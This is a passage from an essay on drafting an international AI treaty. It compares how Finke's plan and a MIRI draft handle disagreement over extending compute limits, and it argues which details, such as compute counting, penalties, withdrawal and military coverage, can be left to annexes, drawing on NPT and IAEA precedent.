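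Both plans have a weakness when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, the parties could then either agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end, so a government that wanted to resume racing might only have to reject every proposal. In the MIRI draft, the limits last until both the United States and China agree to change them, so one government could maintain them for decades after everyone else thought AI was safe. If the danger is human extinction, the MIRI draft's default is better, because governments can still correct an unnecessary delay. But states would be more willing to sign an agreement that expires. A longer first term, with later extensions decided by a large majority, might make the agreement acceptable without letting any single state end it.

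### What an annex could settle

Scher and colleagues defend the gaps in their draft by pointing out that real treaties leave much of their detail to later documents. They call their numbers best guesses and expect many details to go into annexes. Their precedent is the NPT, under which each country agrees its inspection arrangements separately with the IAEA. They also expect AI to be governed by several agreements, as nuclear technology was by the IAEA's statute, the NPT and the American and Soviet arms treaties.

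Technical details can reasonably be left to annexes. Methods of counting compute will change, as will the tests and security standards a licence should require, so it would be a mistake to fix them in articles that are difficult to amend. An annex could also set out the forms for declaring a training run and the time an authority has to review each declaration.

The case for leaving details until later is much weaker for penalties, appeals and jurisdiction over nationals. Parliaments have to write these into law, and in many countries only the legislature can create a serious crime. A government could hardly ask its parliament to ratify a treaty before settling who could be imprisoned under it. The rules for withdrawal also need to be settled beforehand, because a state will want to know how it can leave before it agrees to join. Scher and colleagues do not plan to put these matters in annexes.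 Their articles call for an annex in seven places, all of which concern chips, chip factories or monitoring.

Negotiators could leave the methods for inspecting military sites to an annex, but the treaty itself has to state that the ceiling applies to armed forces. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement shows the risk of leaving this until later, since it lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors.

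The NPT could also safely postpone its details because it already obliged non-nuclear states to accept inspections, named an existing agency, and gave those states 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring an agreement into force. Some states took far longer. An AI treaty could likewise leave its counting rules to an annex if it named the body that would write them, set a deadline, and included a simple rule to apply until then.
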